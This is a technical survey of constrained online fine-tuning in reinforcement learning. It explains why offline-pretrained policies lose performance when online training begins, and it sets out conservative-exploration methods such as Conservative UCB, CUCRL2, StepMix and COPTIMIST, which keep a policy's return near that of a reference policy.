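# Constrained Online Fine-Tuning of Reinforcement-Learning Policies Against a Reference Policy

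## Trained policies and why they get worse when online learning begins

Constrained online fine-tuning is a group of reinforcement-learning methods for improving a policy that already works without letting it get worse along the way. Reinforcement learning trains a policy, the program that chooses actions, by trial and error. The policy acts, its environment returns a number called the reward, and training makes the actions that brought more reward more probable. A robot controller trained this way, or on recorded data, can have skills worth keeping. Engineers often let it continue learning in its environment, expecting it to build on those skills. In many experiments it gets worse first, sometimes failing a task it could do before. Constrained methods require the policy to stay close to a reference policy during this further training, or to collect at least as much reward as the reference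 policy does. Whether that helps depends on why the policy gets worse.

### Policies, returns and values

Researchers usually describe a task as a Markov decision process. At each step, the agent takes an action a in state s, and the environment produces a reward r and a next state s′, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. The policy π, usually a neural network, gives the probability π(a|s) of taking action a in state s. For a simulated running robot, the state holds joint angles and speeds, an action is a set of motor forces, and the reward grows with forward speed.

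One number measures how good a policy is. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, the paper behind a widely used benchmark, define the return as

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀, r₁, … are the rewards in order of time, and E is the average over randomness in the environment and the policy. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for a little over a third as much as an immediate one. From here on, a regression means that J(π) falls below the return of the reference policy.

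The return measures how well a policy performs as a whole, but learning requires a measure of individual actions. Q(s,a) is the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The value of the state, V(s), is the average of Q(s,a) over the policy's choices of action in s. The advantage, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), measures how much better a is than what the policy does there on average.

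Nobody knows the true Q, so many methods train a second network to estimate it. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) uses the customary names, actor for the policy and critic for the value function. The critic learns from transitions, records of the form (s, a, r, s′). For each one, training moves Q(s,a) towards the target

y = r + γQ(s′,a′)

where a′ is an action the policy would take in s′. The target contains another of the critic's own estimates. That saves waiting for an episode to end, but it also copies an error at s′ back to s, and from there to the states before it. The actor's update is simpler, since it just raises the probability of actions with high Q(s,a). The actor has no other information about which actions are good, and so it inherits the critic's mistakes.

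A replay buffer stores transitions for later updates to sample. Off-policy methods can learn from old transitions, including those gathered by another policy, whereas on-policy methods need fresh data from the current policy for each update.

The usual measure of distance between two policies is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. For two distributions P and R over the same actions, it is D(P‖R) = Σ P(a) log(P(a)/R(a)), which is zero when they are equal and grows as P puts more probability on actions that R makes unlikely. The order of the two distributions matters. If P gives two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and R gives each 0.5, D(P‖R) is 0.37 and D(R‖P) is 0.51.

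Much of the work on fine-tuning builds on one of three online algorithms. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) introduced SAC, an off-policy method that maximises reward together with the policy's entropy, or randomness. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018) introduced TD3, which is also off-policy. It trains a deterministic actor and two critics, and uses the lower of the critics' two value estimates. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is on-policy and clips each update, which removes the incentive to move an action's probability far from its previous value.

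Many of the experiments use D4RL, a set of simulated tasks with recorded datasets, typically of a million steps each. Rewards differ in scale between tasks, so researchers normalise returns linearly, with a random policy scoring 0 and an expert scoring 100. For HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the random and expert returns as −280.18 and 12,135.0. A return of 6,000 therefore scores (6,000 + 280.18) / (12,135.0 + 280.18) × 100 = 50.6, and one point equals about 124 units of return.

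### Offline pretraining and the early drop

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on such a dataset alone, without acting in the environment. The policy that produced the data is called the behaviour policy, μ. The dataset contains no evidence about actions that μ never took, but the critic still assigns them values. Some of those values are far too high, and the agent collects no new experience that could correct them. To guard against these errors, value regularisation methods such as CQL (conservative Q-learning) lower the estimates for actions outside the data, while policy constraint methods such as TD3+BC, which adds an imitation term to TD3, keep the actor near the actions in the data. A policy learned only from a limited dataset can usually be improved, so it is then fine-tuned online. The whole sequence is called offline-to-online learning.

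The severity of the drop varies widely. In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) discarded the dataset after pretraining and continued training on kitchen-partial, a D4RL task in which a robot arm handles several kitchen objects. The success rates of CQL and IQL (implicit Q-learning, which avoids evaluating actions outside the data) fell to near zero and never recovered. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025) reports that IQL's performance in Hopper, a one-legged robot, fell steeply at first but then recovered, and after a million steps the policy was better than the original.

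*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures recovery most directly. Over 24 runs, the median time to return to the starting level was 12,000 steps, and the slowest run took at most 38,000. On HalfCheetah with data from a random policy, the relative drop of the paper's proposed method was about seven times as large when the online task was new as when it matched the pretraining task (8.3 against 1.2). A recovery period of 12,000 steps matters little in a simulator but may matter a good deal on a physical machine, and the paper suggests keeping the offline policy as a fallback during recovery.

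Zhou and colleagues use "unlearning" for a drop in performance at the start of fine-tuning from which the policy may recover, and "forgetting" for a loss of the pretrained skill so thorough that recovery becomes nearly impossible. They think some unlearning may be unavoidable, because in a task that rewards only success, a small change in action can lose the entire reward.

### Evaluation mismatch

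Luo, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Optimistic Critic Reconstruction and Constrained Fine-Tuning for General Offline-to-Online RL*, trace much of the trouble to a change of rules between the two phases. When the rule for learning values changes, they call it an evaluation mismatch. CQL is the standard case. Its critic minimises

w · (average Q over the policy's actions − average Q over the dataset's actions) + ½ · average of (Q(s,a) − y)²

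The last term is ordinary value learning. The bracket, which has a positive weight w, lowers the value estimates of actions the policy would take and raises those of actions in the data. An online algorithm such as SAC has no such bracket, so when SAC takes over, the estimates are no longer held down and rise sharply.

A jump in the critic's estimates can harm the policy if some actions' estimates rise more than others, because the actor responds only to differences between actions. Suppose that in some state action A is worth a return of 10 and action B a return of 4, and that the pretrained policy nearly always takes A. A pessimistic critic underestimates both by 8, at 2 and −4, but ranks them correctly. If the agent then tries B and receives 4, the critic raises its estimate of B to 4 and leaves A at 2. The next actor update shifts probability towards B, the worse action, even though the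 critic never overestimated either action.

Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *Cal-QL*, give this explanation for CQL's drop in performance. In their runs, the value estimates were far below the true values at the end of pretraining and jumped when fine-tuning began, and the policy recovered as the estimates reached their proper range. This timing is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it. The two-action example is also weak support, because a policy that takes A most of the time would quickly collect the data to correct A's estimate too. The argument is stronger with a neural network and continuous actions, where exploration noise makes almost every action slightly new and the estimates are corrected unevenly.

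When Nakamoto and colleagues pretrained with CQL and then switched to SAC, still mixing in the old data, the score on kitchen-partial fell from 71 before fine-tuning to 0 at the end, and the average over eleven tasks fell from 42 to 29. On two maze tasks, the same switch raised scores of 64 and 67 to 98. Removing CQL's pessimism is evidently harmless in some tasks, and explaining the decline includes identifying which ones.

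### Improvement mismatch

The actor's rule can change too. In TD3+BC, and in AWAC, which imitates the recorded actions with more weight on those of high estimated advantage, the actor does not simply seek the highest Q. Luo and colleagues describe offline methods in general as maximising Q minus a penalty for departing from the behaviour policy. If the penalty is a KL divergence with weight α, the best policy in each state has a simple form:

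π(a|s) ∝ μ(a|s) · exp(Q(s,a)/α)

An action can therefore have a high probability because it appears often in the data, regardless of the critic's estimate. The policy's most probable action may differ from the critic's highest-valued action, and pretraining does not force them to agree. Luo and colleagues call this the improvement mismatch. It becomes a problem once online training removes μ from the formula and leaves the actor with only Q.

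In another example with the same state, the critic has a different fault. It values A correctly at 10 but overestimates B at 12, when B's true value is 4. The dataset contains A 95 per cent of the time, and α is 2. SAC's best policy follows the same formula without the factor μ.

| | True value | Critic's estimate | Share in the data | Offline policy | Policy after SAC updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
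| Action A | 10 | 10 | 95% | 87% | 27% |
| Action B | 4 | 12 | 5% | 13% | 73% |

The offline policy is worth 0.87 × 10 + 0.13 × 4, or about 9.2. After the switch, the policy's value falls to 5.6 while the critic's estimate of it rises from 10.3 to 11.5, so an engineer who watched only the estimates would see progress. The critic's error was there before the switch, but the pull towards the data had kept the actor from acting on it.

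The policy can also recover in this example. Every time the agent takes B, it observes a return of 4. If each observation moves the estimate a tenth of the way to 4, B's estimate drops below A's after three tries, and after sixteen the policy again takes A nine times in ten. A real critic learns more slowly because its targets contain other estimates and one network has to fit many states at once.

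According to Luo and colleagues' analysis, IQL has both mismatches. Its critic does not evaluate the policy its actor learns, and its actor is trained under a constraint that online training removes.

### Distribution shift

Even if both rules stayed the same, online training would bring the agent to states and actions that the dataset lacks, which is called distribution shift. In an unfamiliar state, the critic has to extrapolate, and its estimates can be too high or too low. The actor moves to the action with the highest estimate, so it favours actions whose values are overestimated. If ten actions are all worth 5 and the errors are symmetric, the largest of the ten estimates will almost always exceed 5. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* demonstrated this bias, which is why TD3 uses the lower of two critics' estimates.

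The targets then spread the error to earlier states. If a state leads to the one in the table with no reward in between, its target at γ = 0.99 is 0.99 × 11.5, or about 11.4, while the updated policy would collect about 5.6 from there. An agent that acts on this estimate will steer towards the bad decision from further away.

The policy has no more information about such states than the critic, since it too was trained only on the data. Luo and colleagues consider the shift inevitable, and their ablations suggest that it harms performance later than the mismatches do. With TD3, fixing the mismatch between actor and critic made learning stable at first, but long-run stability also required a limit on how far the policy could move.

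### One policy, three critics

Luo and colleagues first tried a critic without pessimism, which would solve the problem if pessimism were the only cause. They froze the offline policy and trained a new critic for it on the same dataset, using the ordinary online update. After this "re-evaluation", the critic's update rule stays the same when fine-tuning begins.

They then let SAC and TD3 update the offline policy with three different critics. The first was a re-evaluated critic that stayed fixed while the actor trained. The second also started from re-evaluation but kept updating along with the policy. The third was an "aligned" critic, which they had adjusted to agree with the policy. With either re-evaluated critic, performance fell sharply at the start and did not recover, while with the aligned critic it was stable and good. The fixed critic's values never jump, so in that case the actor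 was following errors the critic already had, as in the table.

Alignment for SAC starts from a property of its best policy, that Q(s,a) = V(s) + α log π(a|s). A policy therefore implies how far apart the values of its actions should be. Luo and colleagues take the offline policy's most probable action, ȧ, as an anchor and cap all the others:

Q′(s,a) = min{ Q(s,a), Q(s,ȧ) − α[log π_off(ȧ|s) − log π_off(a|s)] }

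In the table, A is the anchor, with a value of 10, and the cap lowers B's value from 12 to 6.1. With these values, SAC's best policy is again the offline policy, which chooses A 87% of the time and B 13%. B's value is still too high, but the error no longer changes the actor. TD3's policy doesn't assign probabilities to actions, so with TD3 the cap tightens as an action gets farther from the one the policy would take, up to a limit.

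The aligned critic agrees with the policy by construction, so a stable start is almost guaranteed, and the failure of the other two is more informative. Alignment also assumes that the policy deserves more trust than the critic. If B had really been worth 12, the same formula would have hidden a better action. The procedure can also lower the policy's score before online learning begins. Luo and colleagues report scores from before and after reconstruction and describe the differences as minimal. Most are small, and several are gains, but the TD3 version lowered one HalfCheetah policy's score from 91.99 to 78.64 and one Hopper policy's from 59.26 to 49.95.

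### The Cal-QL and WSRL accounts

Cal-QL (calibrated Q-learning) attributes the drop to the scale of the critic's estimates. Nakamoto and colleagues call a critic calibrated when, in every state of the dataset, its average estimate over the policy's actions is at least the true value of some weaker policy, in practice the behaviour policy. They change one term of CQL's objective so that training stops pushing an estimate down once it falls below V^μ(s), the behaviour policy's value in that state, which they estimate from the returns of recorded episodes. In the pessimism example, a behaviour policy that takes A 95 per cent of the time is worth 9.7. Calibration would keep the critic's average for the policy at or above that figure, so B's correct estimate of 4 could no longer overtake A's. This protects only against actions worse than the behaviour policy, so it helps little when that policy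 is poor.

The best evidence for this account comes from an experiment in which Nakamoto and colleagues compared a narrow dataset with a diverse one on a maze task. A scripted controller had recorded the narrow dataset between one fixed start and one fixed goal. With this dataset, CQL's value estimates were much too low. When fine-tuning began, the estimates rose and the policy's performance dropped and did not recover, while Cal-QL's performance did not drop. With the diverse dataset, the estimates needed little correction and the two methods behaved similarly. Across the eleven benchmark tasks, fine-tuning raised Cal-QL's average score from 44 to 90 and CQL's from 42 to 71.

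Cal-QL keeps sampling the old dataset while it learns online. WSRL (warm-start reinforcement learning) addresses the case where the dataset is no longer available because keeping it is too expensive or not allowed. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a Cal-QL policy with old data making up 25, 10, 5 or 0 per cent of each batch. The less old data they kept, the worse the critic fitted the old distribution, although its error on new data stayed small. Training on a narrow range of recent experience was making the critic less accurate outside that range.

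They also saw the value estimates on new data fall at the start of online training, and they describe a "downward spiral". The first online episodes reach state-action pairs outside the dataset, to which a pessimistic critic assigns very low values, and these values enter the training targets. For example, if a state is correctly valued at 9 but the critic values the next state at 2, the first state's target is about 2 when the reward is zero. The estimates for earlier states then fall in the same way. The policy loses its skill before the estimates recover.

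To limit the decline, WSRL runs the frozen pretrained policy for 5,000 warm-up steps before any update, then trains on that data with SAC and no pessimism. In three environments, leaving out the warm-up gave worse or far more erratic results. Seeding the buffer with the same number of transitions from the old dataset helped less than the warm-up did. This supports the distribution-shift explanation, because the two would have helped about equally if the only problem were a shortage of data. On a peg-insertion task with a real robot arm, the pretrained policy succeeded in 13 of 20 trials. After 18 minutes of fine-tuning, including 11 minutes of warm-up, it succeeded in all 20. Performance still dips at first with WSRL, but it recovers quickly.

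The two accounts differ on the direction of the error and when it arises. Nakamoto and colleagues trace it to pretraining, which leaves value estimates too low, so online experience lifts some bad actions above good ones. Zhou and colleagues place it at the handover to online learning, when unfamiliar data push the estimates lower still. Both can be true, because the settings differ in whether the old data stay available. Zhou and colleagues found the divergence mildest with Cal-QL's critic, which suggests that the scale of the estimates plays some part even without the old data. Keeping those data does not fully solve the problem either. In *Adaptive Replay Buffer for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Lee and Park (2026) describe a dilemma in which old data stabilize early training but can hold back later progress.

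Later work has made it harder to explain the decline by the critic alone, though some of that work still concerns the critic. *Efficient Online RL Fine Tuning with Offline Pre-trained Policy Only* (2025) paired one HalfCheetah policy, which scored 48, with different starting critics. The policy improved faster and reached higher final scores with critics from online runs than with the offline Cal-QL critic, even when the online critic came from a run whose own policy had reached only 12. In *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?*, Dong, Polonsky and colleagues (2026) offer a reason. A pretrained critic estimates the value of actions under the old policy, but fine-tuning requires their value under the policy it will eventually produce. These values differed even when the old policy succeeded almost every time. On six manipulation tasks, pretraining the critic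 brought little benefit over initialising it randomly, and on several it hurt performance.

In *Freeze, Don't Clone*, Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) found a cause on the actor's side. Many methods keep an imitation term during fine-tuning. Once the original data are gone, that term trains the model of good behaviour to copy the agent's recent, narrow experience, and the pretrained behaviour disappears. Making the term ten times weaker or stronger did not prevent the collapse. Stopping the imitation and freezing that model after pretraining raised final success on one manipulation task from 0.40 to 0.85. This change did not help simpler policies, which can represent only one cluster of actions per state. The result matters for any method that holds a policy to a reference, because a reference that changes with the agent does little to preserve the pretrained behaviour.

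The critic-side remedies do not work everywhere, either. In *ANCHOR*, Cho, Im and colleagues (2026) found that none of warm-up, calibration, or a penalty on changes in the critic reliably stopped the early drop when they discarded the old data. Luo and colleagues constrained the policy to stay near the best one found so far, in addition to repairing the critic. This kind of constraint does not require knowing which estimates are wrong, because it limits how far the actor can move based on any estimate, including the correct ones.

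## What "no worse than the reference" can mean

Limiting how far a policy moves from the reference controls its performance only indirectly. An engineer who fine-tunes a working controller usually wants its return to be no worse than before. But a training run produces thousands of policies, so the engineer still has to decide which of them must perform at least as well as the reference, and whether good episodes can make up for bad ones.

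Methods for conservative exploration, the study of how to learn under such a requirement, usually allow small regressions, up to a set loss ε such as 10 per cent. If the reference has a value of 10, a policy with a value of 9.5 is a regression but stays within the limit. In the table, π_k is the policy the agent runs in episode k, and J is the expected total reward of an episode.

| What must match | Condition |
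|---|---|
| The final policy | J(π_K) ≥ (1 − ε) J(π_ref) after the last episode, K |
| The running total | J(π₁) + … + J(π_k) ≥ (1 − ε) k J(π_ref) for every k |
| Every policy | J(π_k) ≥ (1 − ε) J(π_ref) for every k |

A learner that meets the last condition also meets the other two. The running-total condition allows a learner to end with a bad policy if it did well enough earlier.

The final-policy condition suits offline learning because nobody runs the intermediate policies. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the problem as using a dataset and a baseline policy (this literature's term for the reference) to find a new policy that improves on the baseline with high probability. The method in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) counts how often each action appears in each state. If the count is below a chosen threshold,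 the new policy copies the baseline's probability for that action, however good the action looks. Such guarantees require a lot of data. Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues showed in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (2022) that a softened version of this method was not provably safe, although its inventors had claimed it was. They repaired it, but the repaired version needed huge datasets before its bounds became useful.

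In online fine-tuning, the final-policy condition allows any loss of performance during training. The IQL policy whose performance fell steeply in Hopper but ended higher than it began would satisfy this condition.

### Probability, luck and other costs

The learner knows returns only from samples, so most guarantees hold with a probability of at least 1 − δ. That probability can apply to each episode or to the whole run. If each of 1,000 episodes separately meets the condition with probability 0.99, a run has ten failures on average. The main results below are stronger because their probability covers the whole run. At 0.99, about 99 runs in 100 would have no failures.

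J is the expected return, so the return in a single episode can be much lower. A policy that earns 0 or 20 with equal probability has a J of 10. By this measure, it is no worse than a reference with a J of 10, even though it earns nothing in half its episodes.

A performance requirement also differs from a limit on some other quantity, such as wear on a machine. Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, point out that conservative exploration restricts the learning process, whereas a constrained Markov decision process, which limits totals other than return, restricts the policy that learning may produce. The policy with the highest return always satisfies a return requirement, but it may exceed a limit on wear. A new policy can also match the reference's return while wearing the machine out faster, unless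 the reward accounts for wear.

### The exploration budget

The running-total condition comes from work on bandits, which are decision problems without states. In each round the learner picks one of several options, called arms, and receives a random reward. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to test new versions of its website but cannot afford to be more than 10 per cent below its usual revenue at any time. The current website is the default arm. They track a budget, the amount by which the running total exceeds the required total:

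B_k = J(π₁) + … + J(π_k) − (1 − ε) k J(π_ref)

The condition holds as long as B_k is not negative. In the next example, the reference earns 10 per episode, ε is 10 per cent, and the agent runs the reference for 20 episodes before it tries something new that earns nothing.

| | Total return | Required | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 20 reference episodes | 200 | 180 | 20 |
| After one episode with zero return | 200 | 189 | 11 |
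| After two | 200 | 198 | 2 |
| After three | 200 | 207 | −7 |

The rule permits two such episodes and forbids the third. An episode-by-episode rule with the same tolerance would forbid all three, because each earns 0 and every episode would have to earn at least 9.

Each reference episode adds 1 to the budget and each zero-return episode subtracts 9, so the agent needs seven more reference episodes before the constraint allows another failure. A policy worth 8 subtracts only 1 per episode, and a policy worth 12 adds 3, so the constraint loosens as the agent improves.

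The budget is empty at the start, when fine-tuned policies tend to get worse, so the rule excludes an immediate drop. It protects much less later. After 10,000 reference episodes, the budget is 10,000, enough for 1,111 consecutive episodes with zero return. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) uses a stricter allowance for bandits, under which the expected total loss against the baseline may grow only with the logarithm of time, whereas a percentage allowance lets it grow in proportion to time.

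In practice, a new arm's value is unknown. Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, computes a range of plausible values for each arm from the rewards so far. It proposes the arm with the highest upper limit, then uses the lower limits to check whether the budget could become negative. If it could, the algorithm plays the default arm instead.

The usual measure of what this caution costs is regret, the total expected reward lost by not playing the best arm from the start. (Regression compares a policy with the reference, and regret compares the whole run with the best possible policy.) For n rounds and K arms besides the default, whose average reward is μ₀, Wu and colleagues prove a regret of order

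√(nKL) + KL/(εμ₀)

where L grows only logarithmically with n. The first term is the regret of an ordinary, unconstrained learner. The second is the price of the constraint, and halving ε doubles it. A simpler strategy, which saves the whole budget first and then explores freely, multiplies the first term by about 1/(εμ₀), which is 20 when ε is 0.1 and μ₀ is 0.5. Some price is unavoidable. Wu and colleagues show that, in the worst case, every algorithm pays an amount of order K/(εμ₀), even if the condition applies only to the final total.

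### Four conditions for tasks with states

An action in a Markov decision process also changes the state, and with it the rewards available later. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) considers four ways of extending the running-total condition to this setting. The paper deals mainly with tasks that never reset, where the natural measure of a policy is its gain, the long-run average reward per step.

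Their first candidate replaces each arm's expected reward with the gain of the policy in use. But the gain is a policy's average reward per step over the long run, so it depends little on what the policy earns in its first steps. For example, a policy that earns nothing for 100 steps while setting up and then earns 12 per step has a gain of 12. A learner that switches to another such policy every 100 steps would easily satisfy the condition but never earn anything.

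The second compares the rewards the agent actually receives with those the reference would have received. Garcelon and colleagues call this desirable but impossible, because even the optimal policy can violate it through bad luck. Allowing for luck would require a margin that grows with the square root of time. If rewards vary independently with a standard deviation of 5 per step, their total has a standard deviation of 50 after 100 steps and 500 after 10,000. The condition therefore allows a larger and larger absolute shortfall over time, even though the margin shrinks as a share of the total reward.

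The verdict is too strong for bandits. Du, Wang and Huang (2020) guarantee the received reward with certainty in *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems*, provided that the default arm's reward is a known constant and no arm's reward is negative. Before trying another arm, their algorithm checks that the total would still be high enough if that arm gave zero reward. In the example above, it would allow exactly the two failures. The method also works if the default arm's reward varies within a known positive range. In a task with states, the reference's reward is not assured in this way, because it depends on luck and on the state in which the reference takes over.

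The third candidate takes expectations on both sides, which removes the effect of luck. The expectation is over every run the learning algorithm might have had, but the learner sees only one. It could simulate itself in an estimated model of the environment, but that takes a great deal of computation, and the error in the estimated total grows with time. For bandits, Wu and colleagues avoid this problem by enforcing the high-probability condition slightly more strictly, which implies the condition in expectation.

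The fourth candidate, which Garcelon and colleagues adopt, takes the sequence of policies that the agent actually ran and treats it as fixed:

E[total reward | π₁, …, π_t] ≥ (1 − ε) E[total reward | π_ref]

This condition averages over randomness in the environment but not over the other policies the learner might have chosen. It counts the rewards of the first steps, which do not affect the gain, and the learner can check it with data from a single run. The sequence depends on chance, so the guarantee holds with high probability. When the task resets after every episode, the condition becomes the running-total rule in the first table.

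Without resets, the budget is harder to manage than in a bandit. Returning to the reference may not refill it immediately, because the exploratory policy may have left the agent in a state where the reference also does badly, such as when a walking robot has fallen onto its back.

### CUCRL2

CUCRL2 is Garcelon and colleagues' algorithm for the fourth condition. It adds a safety check to UCRL2, an existing exploration algorithm, and works in phases:

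1. It counts the transitions so far and computes a plausible range for every reward and transition probability. With high probability, the real environment lies within these ranges.
2. It finds the policy with the highest gain in any environment within the ranges. This is the candidate.
3. It computes the lowest gain that the candidate could have within the same ranges.
4. It adds this pessimistic estimate to those of the earlier policies. If the total is still high enough, the agent runs the candidate for the whole phase. Otherwise it runs the reference.

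The check also allows for the difference between a policy's first steps and its long-run average. In the paper's inventory problem, where a manager decides how much stock to order, the reference has a gain of 0.565, and the starting state changes its expected total reward by at most 0.651. Its expected total reward over 100 steps is therefore between 55.85 and 57.15. The learner must know both the reference's gain and the bound on the starting state's effect. Running the reference refills the budget and also provides data that narrow the ranges, so the agent keeps learning about the environment.

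Garcelon and colleagues prove that, with high probability, CUCRL2 meets the condition at every step and has regret of order √T over T steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. UCRL2, which has no constraint, has the same rate. When T rises from 10,000 to a million, this regret grows tenfold, so the average loss per step falls to a tenth. The number of steps that follow the reference can also grow like √T. If the task resets, the number of reference episodes grows only logarithmically.

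These results describe rates of growth, and their constants are very large. For the inventory problem, which has seven stock levels and at most seven order sizes, one term of the bound on reference steps exceeds 28 million at ε = 0.1, while the experiment lasted 70,000 steps. The evidence that caution is practical in this problem comes from the experiment. CUCRL2 never broke the condition in the first 15,000 steps, whereas UCRL2 often did, especially when ε was small. CUCRL2 took longer to reach UCRL2's rate of learning, and the delay grew as ε shrank. Garcelon and colleagues ran a version that re-evaluates earlier policies with the latest data, and they note that their regret proof doesn't cover it.

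### When every episode counts

If a robot falls in one episode, having walked well in the previous twenty does not make up for it. Li, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, therefore require every policy to have a value of at least a fixed minimum c, and this must hold for all episodes together with probability 1 − δ. They tolerate a loss of up to κ = J(π_ref) − c in each episode. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) applies the same kind of rule to each round of a bandit.

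The agent can no longer carry unused tolerance over from earlier episodes, so it has to explore within the tolerance of a single episode. Li and colleagues' algorithm, StepMix, builds a policy for each h that follows the reference for the first h steps and an optimistic policy afterwards. It computes a lower bound on each policy's value and picks the smallest h for which that bound is at least c. It then mixes this policy with the one for h − 1 so that the mixture's lower bound is exactly c.

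For example, suppose episodes have three steps, the reference is worth 10 and the minimum is 9. Suppose also that the lower limit is 9.3 if the agent follows the reference for two steps and 8.5 if it follows the reference for only one. These two policies differ only at the second step, where StepMix takes the optimistic action with probability (9.3 − 9)/(9.3 − 8.5) = 0.375. As data accumulate, the lower limits rise and the agent can leave the reference earlier. Reference episodes still make later exploration possible, but by providing information.

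A second algorithm, EpsMix, chooses at random between the reference and the optimistic policy before each episode. If the lower limits on their values are 9.8 and 6, it runs the optimistic policy in about 21 per cent of episodes. The weighted average of the limits is then 9, so the rule holds if the calculation includes the random choice. But in the episodes that use the optimistic policy, the agent runs a policy that may be worth only 6, which is hardly what an engineer would want from an episode-by-episode rule.

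Both algorithms have the same leading regret term as the best unconstrained methods, √(H³SAK) for K episodes of H steps with S states and A actions. The constraint adds terms that barely grow with K, and the largest, for a small tolerance, is

H³SA · Δ₀/κ²

where Δ₀ is the gap between the optimal policy and the reference. Halving the tolerance multiplies this term by four.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, derived a lower bound on the regret added by the easier running-total rule. The bound has κ(κ + Δ₀) where Li and colleagues' result has κ². Li and colleagues describe their result as matching the bound up to a constant, but that factor is 1 + Δ₀/κ, which depends on the problem. If the reference is 4 below the optimum and the tolerance is 1, the factor is 5. It remains open whether the stricter rule adds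 more regret than the easier one.

In tests with five states, five actions and three steps per episode, both algorithms reached the optimal policy without a violation, while an unconstrained method violated the rule early on. Li and colleagues then replaced the known reference with one learned from 5,000 or 8,000 recorded episodes, which had little effect on the results. In theory, the number of recorded episodes needed grows with H⁵, where H is the number of steps per episode, so going from 3 steps to 300 would require ten billion times as many episodes.

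### Checking only on set dates

*Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) relaxes the running-total rule by enforcing it at regular checkpoints, because a manager may review performance only every few days. Between checkpoints, an action is safe if the learner could still pass the next check by playing the reference from then on.

With a check every 20 episodes, the agent in the earlier example can start with two failures, because eighteen reference episodes then bring the total to 180, exactly the required amount. The agent can therefore explore at the start, when it has most to learn, and make up the lost return later. To do this, it has to know when the checks will happen. If a check can come at any time, the agent must satisfy the condition at every step. The reference must also still earn its usual return after the failures,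 which it won't if a failure damages the robot.

When the checks are far enough apart, the constraint no longer adds to the regret bound. In a test on joke ratings from 19,181 users, less frequent checks brought the learner closer to its unconstrained counterpart.

The same paper found that much of the extra regret came from imprecise estimates of the budget. A version that could evaluate the condition exactly had almost the same regret as an unconstrained learner. The real algorithm has to estimate the condition, and adding up a separate pessimistic estimate for every arm exaggerates the uncertainty. Using the total reward received, with a single margin for random variation, reduced regret by 43 per cent in a test with ten arms. Also choosing better among the safe arms increased the reduction to more than 51 per cent.

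### Evaluating policies without a model

The algorithms for tasks with states build a model of the environment from counts, which is practical only for small problems. Daoudi and colleagues replace the model with off-policy evaluation, which estimates a policy's return from episodes recorded under other policies. Their algorithm, COPTIMIST, uses importance sampling, which gives a recorded episode more weight if the new policy is more likely to produce it than the old ones were. The environment's probabilities cancel out of the weight, so the algorithm can compute it without them.

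The weights can become very large in long episodes. If the new policy is 1.2 times as likely to take each recorded action, an episode of 10 steps gets a weight of about 6, and one of 300 steps gets a weight of about 6 × 10²³. One episode can then dominate the estimate. COPTIMIST caps the weights, which makes the estimate steadier but biased. In the experiments, Daoudi and colleagues also avoid multiplying ratios over every step by choosing the policy's parameters at random once per episode and computing the weights from those parameters.

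Daoudi and colleagues prove that COPTIMIST satisfies the running-total rule with high probability and keeps the regret rate of its unconstrained version. The proof requires enough overlap between every new policy and the earlier ones. With an allowed loss of 50 per cent, COPTIMIST never broke the rule in a continuous driving task with 300-step episodes. The researchers capped the theoretical margins because they were so wide, and the formal guarantee doesn't carry over to the capped version. Searching for the best policy is another obstacle. Azize and Gaizi (2021), in *Conservative Optimistic Policy Optimization via Multiple Importance Sampling*, studied an earlier version whose search time grew exponentially with the number of policy parameters, and a neural network has thousands of parameters or more.

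For deep networks, Daoudi and colleagues keep the same structure but without the proof. They train a separate critic to evaluate each candidate policy on the stored data. In one version, five critics evaluate the candidate, and the estimate is their average minus a multiple of their disagreement. If the budget might become negative, the agent runs the reference. Combined with SAC on two simulated robots, this method kept the agent within the condition most of the time, averaged over three runs. However, they had to tighten the condition beyond the intended tolerance to achieve this, because the supposedly pessimistic estimates were still too high.

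This makes the protection depend on a critic, and critic errors are one of the main reasons policies get worse. Disagreement among critics reveals an error only when they make different errors, and five critics trained on the same data can all overestimate the same unfamiliar action.

### Why the proofs do not cover deep networks

The strongest guarantees for tasks with states assume a small, finite set of states, so that the learner can count what happened in each one. If a robot's state consists of 17 numbers and the learner rounds each to ten levels, there are 10¹⁷ states, and nearly all the counts stay at zero. A neural network generalises between states instead, but it has no comparable ranges known to contain the true values. CUCRL2 also assumes that every policy eventually reaches every state, which is false if a robot can get stuck.

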